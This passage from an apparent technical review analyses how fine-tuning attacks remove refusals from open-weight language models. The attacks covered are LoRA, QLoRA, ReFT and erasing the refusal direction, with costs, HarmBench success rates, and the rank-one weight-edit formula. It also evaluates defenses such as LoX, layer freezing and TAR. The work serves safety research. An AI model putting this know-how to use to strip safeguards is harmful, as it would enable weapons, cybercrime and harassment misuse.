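The adapter also reduced refusals on a subject missing from its training data. The team added 103 requests about copyright to the test set, and the model refused about 17 of the resulting 886 requests (1.9 percent). Roughly 12 of those refusals must have been for copyright requests, a much higher rate than in the other categories, even though many of the copyright requests are fairly harmless.

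For comparison, the team tried a prompt trick that requires no training. With it, the original models still refused 35 to 55 percent of the AdvBench requests, while the 7B and 70B LoRA models refused none. The LoRA attack also worked on Mixtral, this time with 4-bit weights, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 0.683 to 0.676.

Gade and colleagues attacked the 13B model on a similar budget. Their version, BadLlama, refused 2.1 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 99 percent for the original and 13.3 percent for WizardLM-uncensored, a public model trained without guardrails. When they allowed three attempts per request, BadLlama refused none. It scored slightly lower than the original on most of eight general benchmarks.

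It is unclear whether BadLlama used LoRA. Gade and colleagues write that training cost less than 200 dollars even without parameter-efficient methods, which suggests full fine-tuning. Volkov, in a later paper in the same series, says it used 8-bit QLoRA and took tens of hours. Full fine-tuning would have been affordable. At the 1.50 dollars per GPU-hour that Gade and colleagues assume, 200 dollars buys 133 GPU-hours. Fully fine-tuning a 13B model needs about 208 GB of memory, which three 80 GB cards can provide if the training texts are short. At the same hourly rate, Meta's original training of the 13B model would have cost about 553,000 dollars.

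### Llama 3 in minutes

Volkov removed the refusals of Llama 3 8B with QLoRA in five minutes on one A100, a data-center GPU, for less than 50 cents. The 70B model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. On a free Google Colab GPU, the 8B run took 30 minutes.

These prices cover only GPU time. Volkov reused harmful datasets from the two earlier papers, whereas Lermen and colleagues counted the cost of making theirs. The drop from $200 to $2.50 therefore overstates how much cheaper the whole attack became, although someone who already has suitable data pays only for the GPU.

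The test was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a classifier that judges whether the model complied with each one. The figures are attack success rates, in percent, for the QLoRA versions.

| Category | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 3.6 | 96.4 | 7.1 | 96.4 |
| Cybercrime | 17.9 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 100 |
| Harassment | 0 | 96.0 | 8.0 | 100 |
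| Illegal activities | 3.1 | 95.4 | 6.2 | 96.9 |
| Misinformation | 23.1 | 96.9 | 40.0 | 93.9 |
| General harm | 13.6 | 86.4 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| Copyright | 27.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 |

Copyright is the exception because HarmBench scores it differently. In the other categories, an attempt at harm counts as a success even if it fails, so malware that does not compile still counts. A copyright request succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text correctly, and a model that has stopped refusing may not have memorized the text.

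Volkov also tried two faster methods. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small correction to the model's activations, with 10 to 30 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA. Refusal orthogonalization requires no training and removes a single direction associated with refusal from the activations. An attacker can make the same change permanently in the weights. The best times Volkov gives are one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. He reports a speed-up of three to five times, which matches the 8B result, but the 70B time fell only from 45 minutes to 30, a speed-up of one and a half times.

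### Which savings came from LoRA

Volkov attributes the low cost to three techniques. LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters by three to four orders of magnitude. Quantization shrinks the frozen weights to a quarter of their size. FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that moves less data inside the GPU, makes training eight times faster.

LoRA raised training throughput on GPT-3 by only about a third when Hu and colleagues measured it, so Volkov's suggestion that training cost falls with the number of trainable parameters is misleading about time. LoRA and quantization mostly determine whether the job fits on one GPU. How long it then takes depends more on the attention code and the amount of training data. Volkov did not disable the techniques one at a time, so his runs don't show how much each contributed. FlashAttention also speeds up full fine-tuning, so attackers who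 use that method can get the same kind of speedup.

The same caution applies to Volkov's report that the GPU time for removing safety training fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from ordinary instruction tuning, not measured in an attack. Fine-tuning the 7B Alpaca model took 24 GPU-hours, and the figure scales this up to 65B, the size a model then needed to match Llama 3 8B on MMLU. About a factor of eight in the decline therefore comes from better small models. Volkov's two datasets, with about 18,000 and 5,000 examples, are also three to ten times smaller than Alpaca's. LoRA may account for only a modest part of the remaining decline.

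A full-parameter version of the 70B attack would probably also have been cheap. Even with ten times the GPU time of Volkov's run, it would have cost less than 25 dollars at the same rate. But the attacker would have had to rent at least 14 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each at once and get them to work together, and setting this up might well have cost more than the training.

### How far the evidence goes

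None of these studies ran full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same data. A reader of the forum post *LoRA fine-tuning efficiently undoes safety training* asked whether the results would be similar without LoRA, and was told that normal fine-tuning works too, with a reference to an experiment by Yang and colleagues. According to Gade and colleagues, that experiment used 100 harmful examples and got harmful answers to 98.5 percent of test requests from the 7B model and 99.5 percent from the 13B. But Yang and colleagues used different data and a different test, so we can conclude only that both types of update can remove nearly all refusals.

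When a LoRA model refuses only 5 of 783 requests, full fine-tuning can lower the refusal rate by at most another 0.6 percentage points. Any advantage it has must then be in the quality of the answers or in how much general ability the model keeps, and the studies measured both less carefully than refusals.

The refusal counts for the 70B model are fairly reliable. Lermen and colleagues searched for stock phrases, but a person also read all 886 RefusalBench answers from the LoRA model, and they used the higher count of refusals. For AdvBench they used only phrase matching. They needed a separate list of phrases for Mixtral, so phrase matching depends on how each model words its refusals.

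Only the BadLlama study rated how useful the harmful answers were. Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to judge whether each answer was a refusal, without telling them which model had written it. BadLlama followed 99.5 percent of requests in most categories and 90 percent of requests for hate speech. An evaluator then scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness, and BadLlama's averages fell between 0.5 and 1. These scores are useful evidence, but they come from one person and from the only model whose update type is in doubt.

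Volkov planned to compare answer quality in a later version and says only that the answers seem reasonable. The scores in his appendix suggest some damage. On a shortened version of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 8B model fell from 76.0 to 67.6 percent after QLoRA and the 70B model from 91.6 to 87.0. The 8B model's relative drop of 11 percent exceeds the 10 percent limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a successful attack, though they applied that limit to a different test. The shortened tests are also noisy, and the 8B model's score on the shortened MMLU barely changed.

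ReFT is a clearer example of how an attack success rate can miss a lost capability. For the 8B model, its success rates in most harmful categories were close to QLoRA's, but success on copyright requests fell from 27 to 2 percent. For the 70B model, success on copyright requests fell from 33 to 1 percent. Refusal orthogonalization did not lower either figure. ReFT apparently disrupted exact recall, which a classifier that only checks for attempts at harm would not detect.

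Lermen, Gade and Volkov all kept their training data private, so nobody can repeat their experiments exactly. Later work with other models makes the basic finding hard to doubt. For example, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports in an appendix that LoRA removed the safeguards of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in as few as 70 training steps. LoRA is enough to remove refusals at every size from 7B to 70B, but it is still unknown whether full fine-tuning would have produced a more capable harmful model.

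### What changes at a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models of 2026 are more than ten times the size of Llama 3 70B. Most are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks (experts) and only a few process each token. This keeps computation low, but every expert must still be in memory during training.

*How Fireworks scales frontier model training* lists the hardware that Fireworks AI, a company that rents out training and serving capacity, uses for each model. The table adds an hourly price to these figures. For full fine-tuning, it uses the $11 per hour that Together AI, a competitor, charges for a B200. This GPU has more than twice the memory of an 80 GB card. For LoRA, the table uses $8, the lowest hourly rate Fireworks AI lists for dedicated training, so the true price may be higher.

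| Model | Update type | GPUs | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Full | 4 B200 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Full | 8 B200 | 88 |
| Qwen3 235B | Full | 16 B200 | 176 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Full | 32 B200 | 352 |
| Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Full | 64 B200 | 704 |
| Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | LoRA | 8 B300 | 64 or more |

These setups can handle texts of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. Training on short requests and answers takes less memory for activations, so an attacker could manage with somewhat less hardware.

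For Kimi K2.5, LoRA fits on a single server with eight GPUs, while full fine-tuning needs eight times as many. It fits there only because Fireworks AI compresses the frozen experts to about a quarter of their normal size, as QLoRA does. For full fine-tuning of the largest models, the company combines four ways of dividing the work across the cluster. The company also had to fix nine bugs that made the gradients wrong before a much smaller model, Qwen3.5 35B, would train correctly. An attacker working alone would face the same kinds of engineering problems.

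*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls full fine-tuning of models with billions of parameters infeasible for individual users and small institutes. Judging by the rental prices, this seems overstated for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The claim is more accurate at a trillion parameters, where one day of full fine-tuning would cost about $17,000, though a company or a well-funded criminal group could pay that.

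LoRA's memory advantage can also shrink in mixture-of-experts models, because each expert gets its own adapter. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), rank-64 adapters on every linear layer of an 80-billion-parameter model with 512 experts had 8.9 billion trainable parameters, equal to 11 percent of the model's size. By the usual count of bytes per weight, that run needs about 300 GB before activations, while full fine-tuning needs 1,275 GB. LoRA thus reduces memory by a factor of about four, compared with seven or eight for Llama 3 8B at rank 16. A lower rank would restore most of the advantage.

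The same experiment is some of the best evidence on whether full fine-tuning is worth the extra hardware at this scale, although it used ordinary data and did not involve removing safeguards. After the researchers corrected a learning rate that was too high for full fine-tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached losses within 0.003 nats of each other.

Safety researchers also sometimes lack the hardware for full fine-tuning. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), which tested models including Qwen3 32B, left out some full fine-tuning runs for lack of computing power. Published attacks on larger models are more likely to have used only LoRA, and the absence of a full-parameter result is weak evidence of how well such an attack would work.

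### LoRA as a service

An attacker using LoRA doesn't even need their own server, because they can train on one that a company shares among its customers. LoRA leaves the base model frozen, so the company can keep a single copy in memory and let many customers train their own adapters on it. Full fine-tuning changes the base model, so each customer needs a separate copy and the GPUs to hold it.

Two companies sell LoRA training on models of this size. Thinking Machines opened its Tinker service to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (*Tinker*). Tinker trains adapters, which spreads the cost of the base model over many training runs (*Fine-Tuning Simplified*).

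Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, Fireworks AI trained adapters on K3 to solve arithmetic puzzles and to cross a grid without falling into holes. A small reinforcement-learning run with about 860,000 training tokens costs about 65 dollars and takes 30 to 60 minutes. At Fireworks AI's list price of 32.55 dollars per million tokens, training accounts for about 28 dollars of that, and most of the rest pays for the answers the model generates during the run.

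A small LoRA run on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model costs about a third of what Lermen and colleagues budgeted for a 70B model in 2023. The training tasks were harmless, so the results indicate the price of training but not how well K3's refusals would hold up. If the hardware needed for full fine-tuning grows in proportion to model size, K3 would need about 180 B200s, which would cost roughly 2,000 dollars an hour.

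Using a training service also reintroduces a company that could refuse the job. An attacker can avoid this by renting bare GPUs and running the training privately, but this is a much bigger undertaking at K3's size. The company has less control after training. According to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training*, customers can download their adapters and merge them with the public weights on their own machines.

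The service's GPU quota is a cruder barrier to full fine-tuning. An account with a payment method gets 32 B200s, which matches the listed setup for Qwen3.5 397B but is half the number needed for Kimi K2.5. A customer who wants to change all the weights of a trillion-parameter model therefore has to contact the company first.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tested how much a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They do not report what their own runs cost. For scale, a million dollars would rent the 64-GPU setup for Kimi K2.5 for about two months.

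In one version, the team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to near 0 percent, and with mild tuning of the settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Other versions also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, with a web browser or a computer terminal to practice on.

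In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In hacking competitions, it improved by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3. It solved none of the more realistic network exercises without hints.

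OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI considers that a capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm. The finding applies to a model and its competitors from mid-2025. Later open-weight models are far more capable, so the same attack on one of them could produce a different result.

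Wallace and colleagues do not say whether they trained all the weights or an adapter. They probably trained all the weights, since they used the software with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models. Because this is unconfirmed, their attack, the most expensive in the literature, cannot be used as a full-parameter result to compare with the LoRA studies. The distinction may matter less here than elsewhere, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

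Most of the improvement in biology in the study came from removing refusals and from the browser. The released model scored 0 on one test of long written answers because it refused, while the fine-tuned one beat the human experts. The cyber model gained little, and the original had never refused the cyber tasks. LoRA had already removed refusals from other models for a few dollars.

Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker could train gpt-oss further on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI filtered out of its pretraining data, which they did not try. They suspect that quick gains would be hard to get this way, because gpt-oss did no worse in biology than a similar OpenAI model with twice as much biology in its training data. But they also list such training among the things that might have improved the model further. Fireworks AI, which sells both full fine-tuning and LoRA, recommends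 full fine-tuning for jobs like this one, where a model has to learn a new field, and LoRA for changes in behavior.

### Who can choose full fine-tuning

Many people who want an unrestricted model don't have to train one, because someone else has already released one. Volkov notes that a public version of Llama 3 70B without refusals appeared 20 days after the model's release. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails in open-weight models that others had already modified in this way. The choice between full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning matters to whoever makes the first modified copy or wants to add something to it.

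At 8 billion parameters, practically anyone can use either method, since LoRA costs less than a dollar and full fine-tuning perhaps tens of dollars on rented hardware. At 70 billion, a skilled individual can do full fine-tuning with a rented server and some experience of training on several GPUs. Between 200 and 400 billion, it takes two to four connected servers. Renting them still costs only hundreds of dollars an hour, but the engineering becomes a serious obstacle for anyone who does not use a training service. At a trillion parameters and above, full fine-tuning is realistic for companies, governments and well-funded groups, while an individual can still afford LoRA.

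The larger budget helps very little with removing refusals, because LoRA leaves so few. It might be more useful to an attacker who wants to restore knowledge that a developer removed or filtered out, or who faces a defense that blocks LoRA.

A defense that stops LoRA but not full fine-tuning is therefore more valuable on a larger model. On an 8B model, it would set an attacker back an afternoon and a few dollars. On Kimi K2.5, the attacker would need eight servers instead of one, and would have to rent a cluster at 700 dollars an hour instead of using a service that charges by the token. A defense that stops full fine-tuning but not LoRA protects very little at any size, because it leaves the cheaper attack open.

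## Why a small update is enough to switch off refusal

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on only ten harmful examples, and after five weight updates it complied fully with half of their test requests. Training this brief cannot teach a model much, so the model probably already had the knowledge to answer. Its refusals probably depend on a small part of its computation that a low-rank change can disable.

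### One direction in the activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B), and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers that can be present more or less strongly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a single direction in each model that controls refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations made the model answer most harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

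The paper also compares erasing the refusal direction with an ordinary LoRA attack on Llama 3 8B. The loss in the last column measures how badly each modified model predicts the original model's answers to harmless instructions.

| Llama 3 8B | Refusals | Answers judged safe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Direction erased | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0% | 8% | 0.273 |

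LoRA removed slightly more of the safety behavior and changed more of the model's other behavior. Some of that extra change probably comes from the training data, because another model had written the harmful answers.

Erasing the direction lowered the 13 models' scores on general benchmarks by less than 1 percent on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which every model lost between 1 and 6 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what safety training covers.

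The edited Llama 2 7B could still decline requests when told to avoid harmful content. It complied with only 22.6 percent of HarmBench requests with Meta's default system prompt, which gives that instruction, and 79.9 percent without the prompt. This hardly helps a developer of open weights, since an attacker can leave the prompt out.

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in four base models, which have had no safety training. It was strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones, much as in the chat versions. Safety training therefore seems to connect refusal to a distinction that the model learned in pretraining. If so, an attacker only has to break that connection, which would explain why fine-tuning on a handful of examples can switch off refusal.

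A single direction is enough to switch off most refusals in these models, but later research shows that it does not fully describe how they refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests, and found a different direction for each. Some components of refusal remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing.

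### Why erasing a direction is a rank-one change

Let $W$ be an $m \times n$ weight matrix and $\hat r$ a column of $m$ numbers with length one that gives the direction. For an input $x$, the part of the output $Wx$ that lies along $\hat r$ is $\hat r\,(\hat r^\top W x)$. Subtracting it for every possible input gives

$$W' = W - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top W).$$

The change is the column $-\hat r$ times the row $\hat r^\top W$, so its rank is one (or zero, if $W$'s outputs have no component along $\hat r$). A rank-one LoRA adapter can therefore store it exactly, with $B = -\hat r$, $A = \hat r^\top W$ and $s = 1$. For a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix in Llama 3 8B, that takes 18,432 numbers instead of 58.7 million, even though the change can affect every entry of the matrix.

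Erasing $d$ independent directions from a weight matrix takes a change of rank at most $d$. A rank-16 adapter can erase up to 16 directions from each matrix it covers, so LoRA could switch off refusal even if refusal depended on several directions.

The formula shows that a suitable low-rank change exists, but an attacker who fine-tunes also needs training to find one. The first training step suggests why this is easy. Suppose the gradient consists mainly of one term, $G = \hat r c^\top$, where $c$ describes which inputs should trigger a push along $\hat r$. LoRA's compressed gradient is then

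$$G A^\top A = \hat r\,(A^\top A c)^\top.$$

The random matrix $A$ distorts $c$ but leaves $\hat r$ unchanged, so LoRA's first step moves the layer's output along the same line as full fine-tuning and differs only in which inputs trigger the change. An attacker who wants the model to comply with every request has little need for the change to be selective. This argument assumes plain gradient descent and a simplified gradient, so it is an intuition rather than a proof about real attacks.

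Experiments with very small updates fit this intuition. ReFT, which trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, also removed most refusals when Volkov applied it to Llama 3. A low-rank update is also enough to add refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), rank-one adapters on the feed-forward layers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the best results for both safety and reasoning.

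### How much of the weights refusal needs

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) separately estimated how much each weight in Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B matters for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. The weights that matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks made up about 3 percent of the total. In a similar analysis of the components (ranks) of each weight matrix, the share was about 2.5 percent, or fewer than 100 of 4,096.

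Removing either part raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90 percent, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent (the original 7B model scored 58). In one case, a change of rank six or less in each matrix made the model comply with 71 percent of requests and left accuracy at 58 percent. The success rate rose to 97 percent with prompts chosen to weaken the model further, and to 91 percent with sampling settings chosen for the same purpose.

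Separating safety from general ability was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed just the component that mattered most for refusing, without checking whether ordinary tasks also used it, accuracy fell to 38 percent. The small shares therefore cover what an attacker can remove without much loss of general ability, not everything the model uses to recognize and decline harmful requests, much of which it also needs for other work.

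One defense is to freeze the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7B model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, the harmless instruction set. The table shows attack success rates.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
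| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of all weights, starting with the most safety-critical, noticeably helped preserve refusal after fine-tuning on ten examples, but barely helped after fine-tuning on a hundred. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original mechanism. Their absolute attack success rates are probably too high, because they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but this should affect comparisons between conditions less.

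This experiment probably used full fine-tuning, since it followed the setup of Qi and colleagues. Freezing scattered weights also makes little sense with ordinary LoRA, because the product $BA$ generally changes every entry of a weight matrix.

### Strengthening the low-rank part

If safety training makes a low-rank change, a developer could try making that change larger before release. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse and subtracted the base model's weights to isolate the safety update, $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$. Its six strongest components in each matrix were enough to reproduce the model's refusals. In three other models, three were enough. LoX adds an extra copy of these components:

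$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}}).$$

Here $\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps the $k$ strongest components. The method needs no training, and with $\alpha = 1.25$ it scales these components to 2.25 times their original strength.

Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the datasets Qi and colleagues had used. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 63 percent without LoX and 9 percent with it. After training on Alpaca, the rates were 32 percent without LoX and 9 percent with it. After training on the ten identity-shift examples, they were 84 percent without LoX and 42 percent with it, but the 42 percent is the average of three runs that ended at 12, 38 and 77 percent.

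The benefit of LoX depended on the model. For a Llama 2 trained to refuse with a third as much data, LoX raised the success rate of the identity-shift attack from 69 to 81 percent. It also lowered the main model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any attack.

Perin and colleagues assume an attacker who can use any fine-tuning method, but they do not say which type of update they used in their own attacks. Their settings include no adapter or rank, which suggests full fine-tuning, and they report no comparison with LoRA. They varied the learning rate and training length only on two harmless datasets. LoX gave no benefit on school mathematics at the highest learning rate.

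The missing LoRA test matters because LoX's protection is low-rank. The extra term has rank six at most, so a rank-16 adapter on the same matrices could cancel it exactly with ten ranks left over. Since the adapter has enough capacity, any resistance LoX has to LoRA must come from making the necessary change harder to find during training.

It is also doubtful that these components hold safety in particular. Perin and colleagues support the idea by reporting that the share of the model's total change lying in the strongest safety directions falls after fine-tuning, but any new change outside those directions lowers the share, even if the safety part stays intact. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They restricted fine-tuning updates to the strongest directions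 of the safety update. Compared with random directions, these directions increased both the harmfulness produced by harmful training and the usefulness produced by mathematics training. Removing the same directions from an update trained on mixed data reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that some low-rank change removes refusal from Llama 2 with little loss of capability. An attacker needs only one such change. Defending a model by filtering updates is harder, because the filter must block every harmful change while allowing useful ones, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no set of directions that separates the two.

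### Where the damage goes when layers are frozen

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studied where in a model a LoRA attack does its damage and whether a defender can protect that part. Lee, Lee and colleagues attacked six chat models from four families with rank-16 LoRA, using 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples and three random seeds per setting.

A simple classifier trained on the original model's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well above chance in the attacked models. But the two kinds of prompt were nearly as separable in base models without safety training, so this result is weak evidence about what remains of the safety training.

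To locate the damage, Lee and colleagues ran the original and attacked models side by side and replaced the attacked model's activations at one layer with the original's. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the replacement restored at most 5 percent of refusals at layer 12 but 77 to 91 percent at layer 15. The attack had also changed the later layers, but they still produced refusals when they received the original model's activations. The other models had similar transitions, mostly around the middle of the network, though in Yi-1.5 9B the transition came four-fifths of the way up.

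They then froze every layer up to roughly that point and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The table shows the range across the three seeds, in percent. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as harmful.

| Model and update type | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after, frozen | Unsafe, not frozen | Unsafe, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
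| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu 3 8B, LoRA | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo 2 7B, LoRA | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo 2 13B, LoRA | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LoRA | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5 9B, LoRA | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 96–98 | 67–85 |

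Freezing did not preserve refusals in any model or against either update type. It made the answers less harmful, however, especially in OLMo 2 13B. Many of the additional safe answers repeat the request and then call it illegal or unethical, so they are not counted as refusals.

On Llama, full fine-tuning with frozen layers produced fewer unsafe answers than LoRA with the same layers frozen. This is a rare direct comparison on the same data, and it doesn't suggest that LoRA is the weaker attack. But the two methods used different optimizers, and LoRA changed only the attention matrices, so the type of update may not be the only cause of the gap.

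Freezing the first 18 layers of Llama moved the damage upward, so replacing activations restored refusals only from about layer 27 upward, 12 layers higher than before. In the other five models, the damage also appeared above the frozen layers. Changing only the last layer still reduced refusals to 13 percent or less in four of the six models, but refusals stayed at 90 percent or more in OLMo 2 13B. Models therefore differ in how easily the damage can move, and the reasons remain unclear.

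Freezing works better against very small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama kept 91 to 96 percent of its refusals when the layers were frozen and at most 5 percent when they were not. The protection held at ten examples but collapsed by 25. When 5 percent of a 100-example training set was harmful, the model with frozen layers refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests and still learned the intended task. At 15 percent harmful data, it refused only 8 to 14 percent.

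This could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. It cannot protect open weights, because anyone who downloads the model runs their own training program and can leave out the freeze. The same is true of SPPFT, an earlier defense that freezes a band of middle layers during full fine-tuning. Its developers tested it on backdoors and ordinary data. When Lee and colleagues trained on harmful answers with the published bands frozen, refusal rates fell to between 0 and 19 percent on four models.

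Attacks on refusal are often close to rank two, but they can have a higher rank. Lee and colleagues also tried to repair attacked models by removing the two strongest directions from each matrix's update. After short attacks on the attention matrices, this brought refusals back to between 76 and 100 percent on four models, so most of the damage lay in those two directions. On Llama, only 34 percent of refusals returned after longer training on more matrices, and none returned when the attacker deliberately spread the update over nearly all 16 available directions.

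The study used one harmful dataset and never more than 100 examples. Llama was the only model on which it mapped in detail how the damage moves.

### Defenses that spread refusal out or remove the knowledge

The models in these experiments had ordinary safety training, apart from those strengthened with LoX. The results explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well against Llama 2 in 2023. Both can make the small change needed. But the results don't show that a small change would also defeat a model built to resist tampering.

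Suppose a defense made refusal depend on 100 independent directions in the output of one matrix. Erasing all of them there would take a rank-100 change to that matrix, which full fine-tuning can make but a rank-16 adapter cannot. This would come close to what Lermen and colleagues proposed, a guarantee against LoRA up to a certain rank.

An attacker can also push the model toward compliance without erasing the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues pushed Llama 3 8B's activations away from refusal at a single layer, refusals fell to 1 percent, the same as when they erased the direction throughout the model. A defense that spreads refusal widely could therefore still be vulnerable to a simple push. A rank-16 adapter on all seven modules of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers can write to 3,584 directions in total, and Lee and colleagues found that training uses other layers when the usual ones are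 unavailable. The rank of one matrix's update is therefore a poor guide to what the whole adapter can do.

A defense might make training unlikely to find a low-rank update, even if such an update could still switch off refusal. LoRA and full fine-tuning could then perform very differently, since they follow different paths from the first step. A direct edit of the weights, like the one Arditi and colleagues made, needs no gradient training, so it might avoid the obstacle entirely.

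A small update is least likely to be enough when a developer has removed hazardous knowledge instead of only training the model to refuse, because restoring that knowledge may take more capacity than a low-rank update has.

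## TAR: a defense trained against full fine-tuning and broken by LoRA

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that fine-tuning cannot restore it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulate attacks on their model during training and adjust its weights until those attacks fail. All the simulated attacks use full-parameter fine-tuning. In their tests, the finished model withstood most full-parameter attacks, but LoRA restored nearly all of its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

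A low-rank update evidently had enough capacity for this. The way each attack begins probably matters more.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR starts from the chat version of Llama 3 8B and has two stages. The first is an unlearning method called Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random direction to each token and trains the model to align its activations on hazardous text with these directions. A second loss term trains the model on harmless text as usual to preserve its other abilities. Random Mapping resembles RMU and is about as fragile. It lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, close to chance, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6 percent on average.

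The second stage is meant to fix this. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, producing attacked weights $\theta' = \text{attack}(\theta)$. It tests the attacked model on hazardous text that the simulated attack did not use. Then it returns to $\theta$ and changes it so that the same attack should do worse next time. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds on eight 80 GB GPUs, which comes to 48,000 simulated steps at one attack per round.

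The training minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the tamper-resistance loss, averaged over the attacks that the developer simulates. The second term keeps the model useful. The two constants $\lambda$ set the relative weight of the terms, which is 4 to 1 in the biology version.

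For hazardous knowledge, the tamper-resistance loss is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and it peaks at $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$ nats when the model gives all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary equal probability. Minimizing this loss pushes the attacked model toward random guessing at every token.

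An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss was high at the start of the simulated attack but quickly fell. When they maximized entropy instead, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps. TAR also measures entropy at several points along each simulated attack instead of only at the end.

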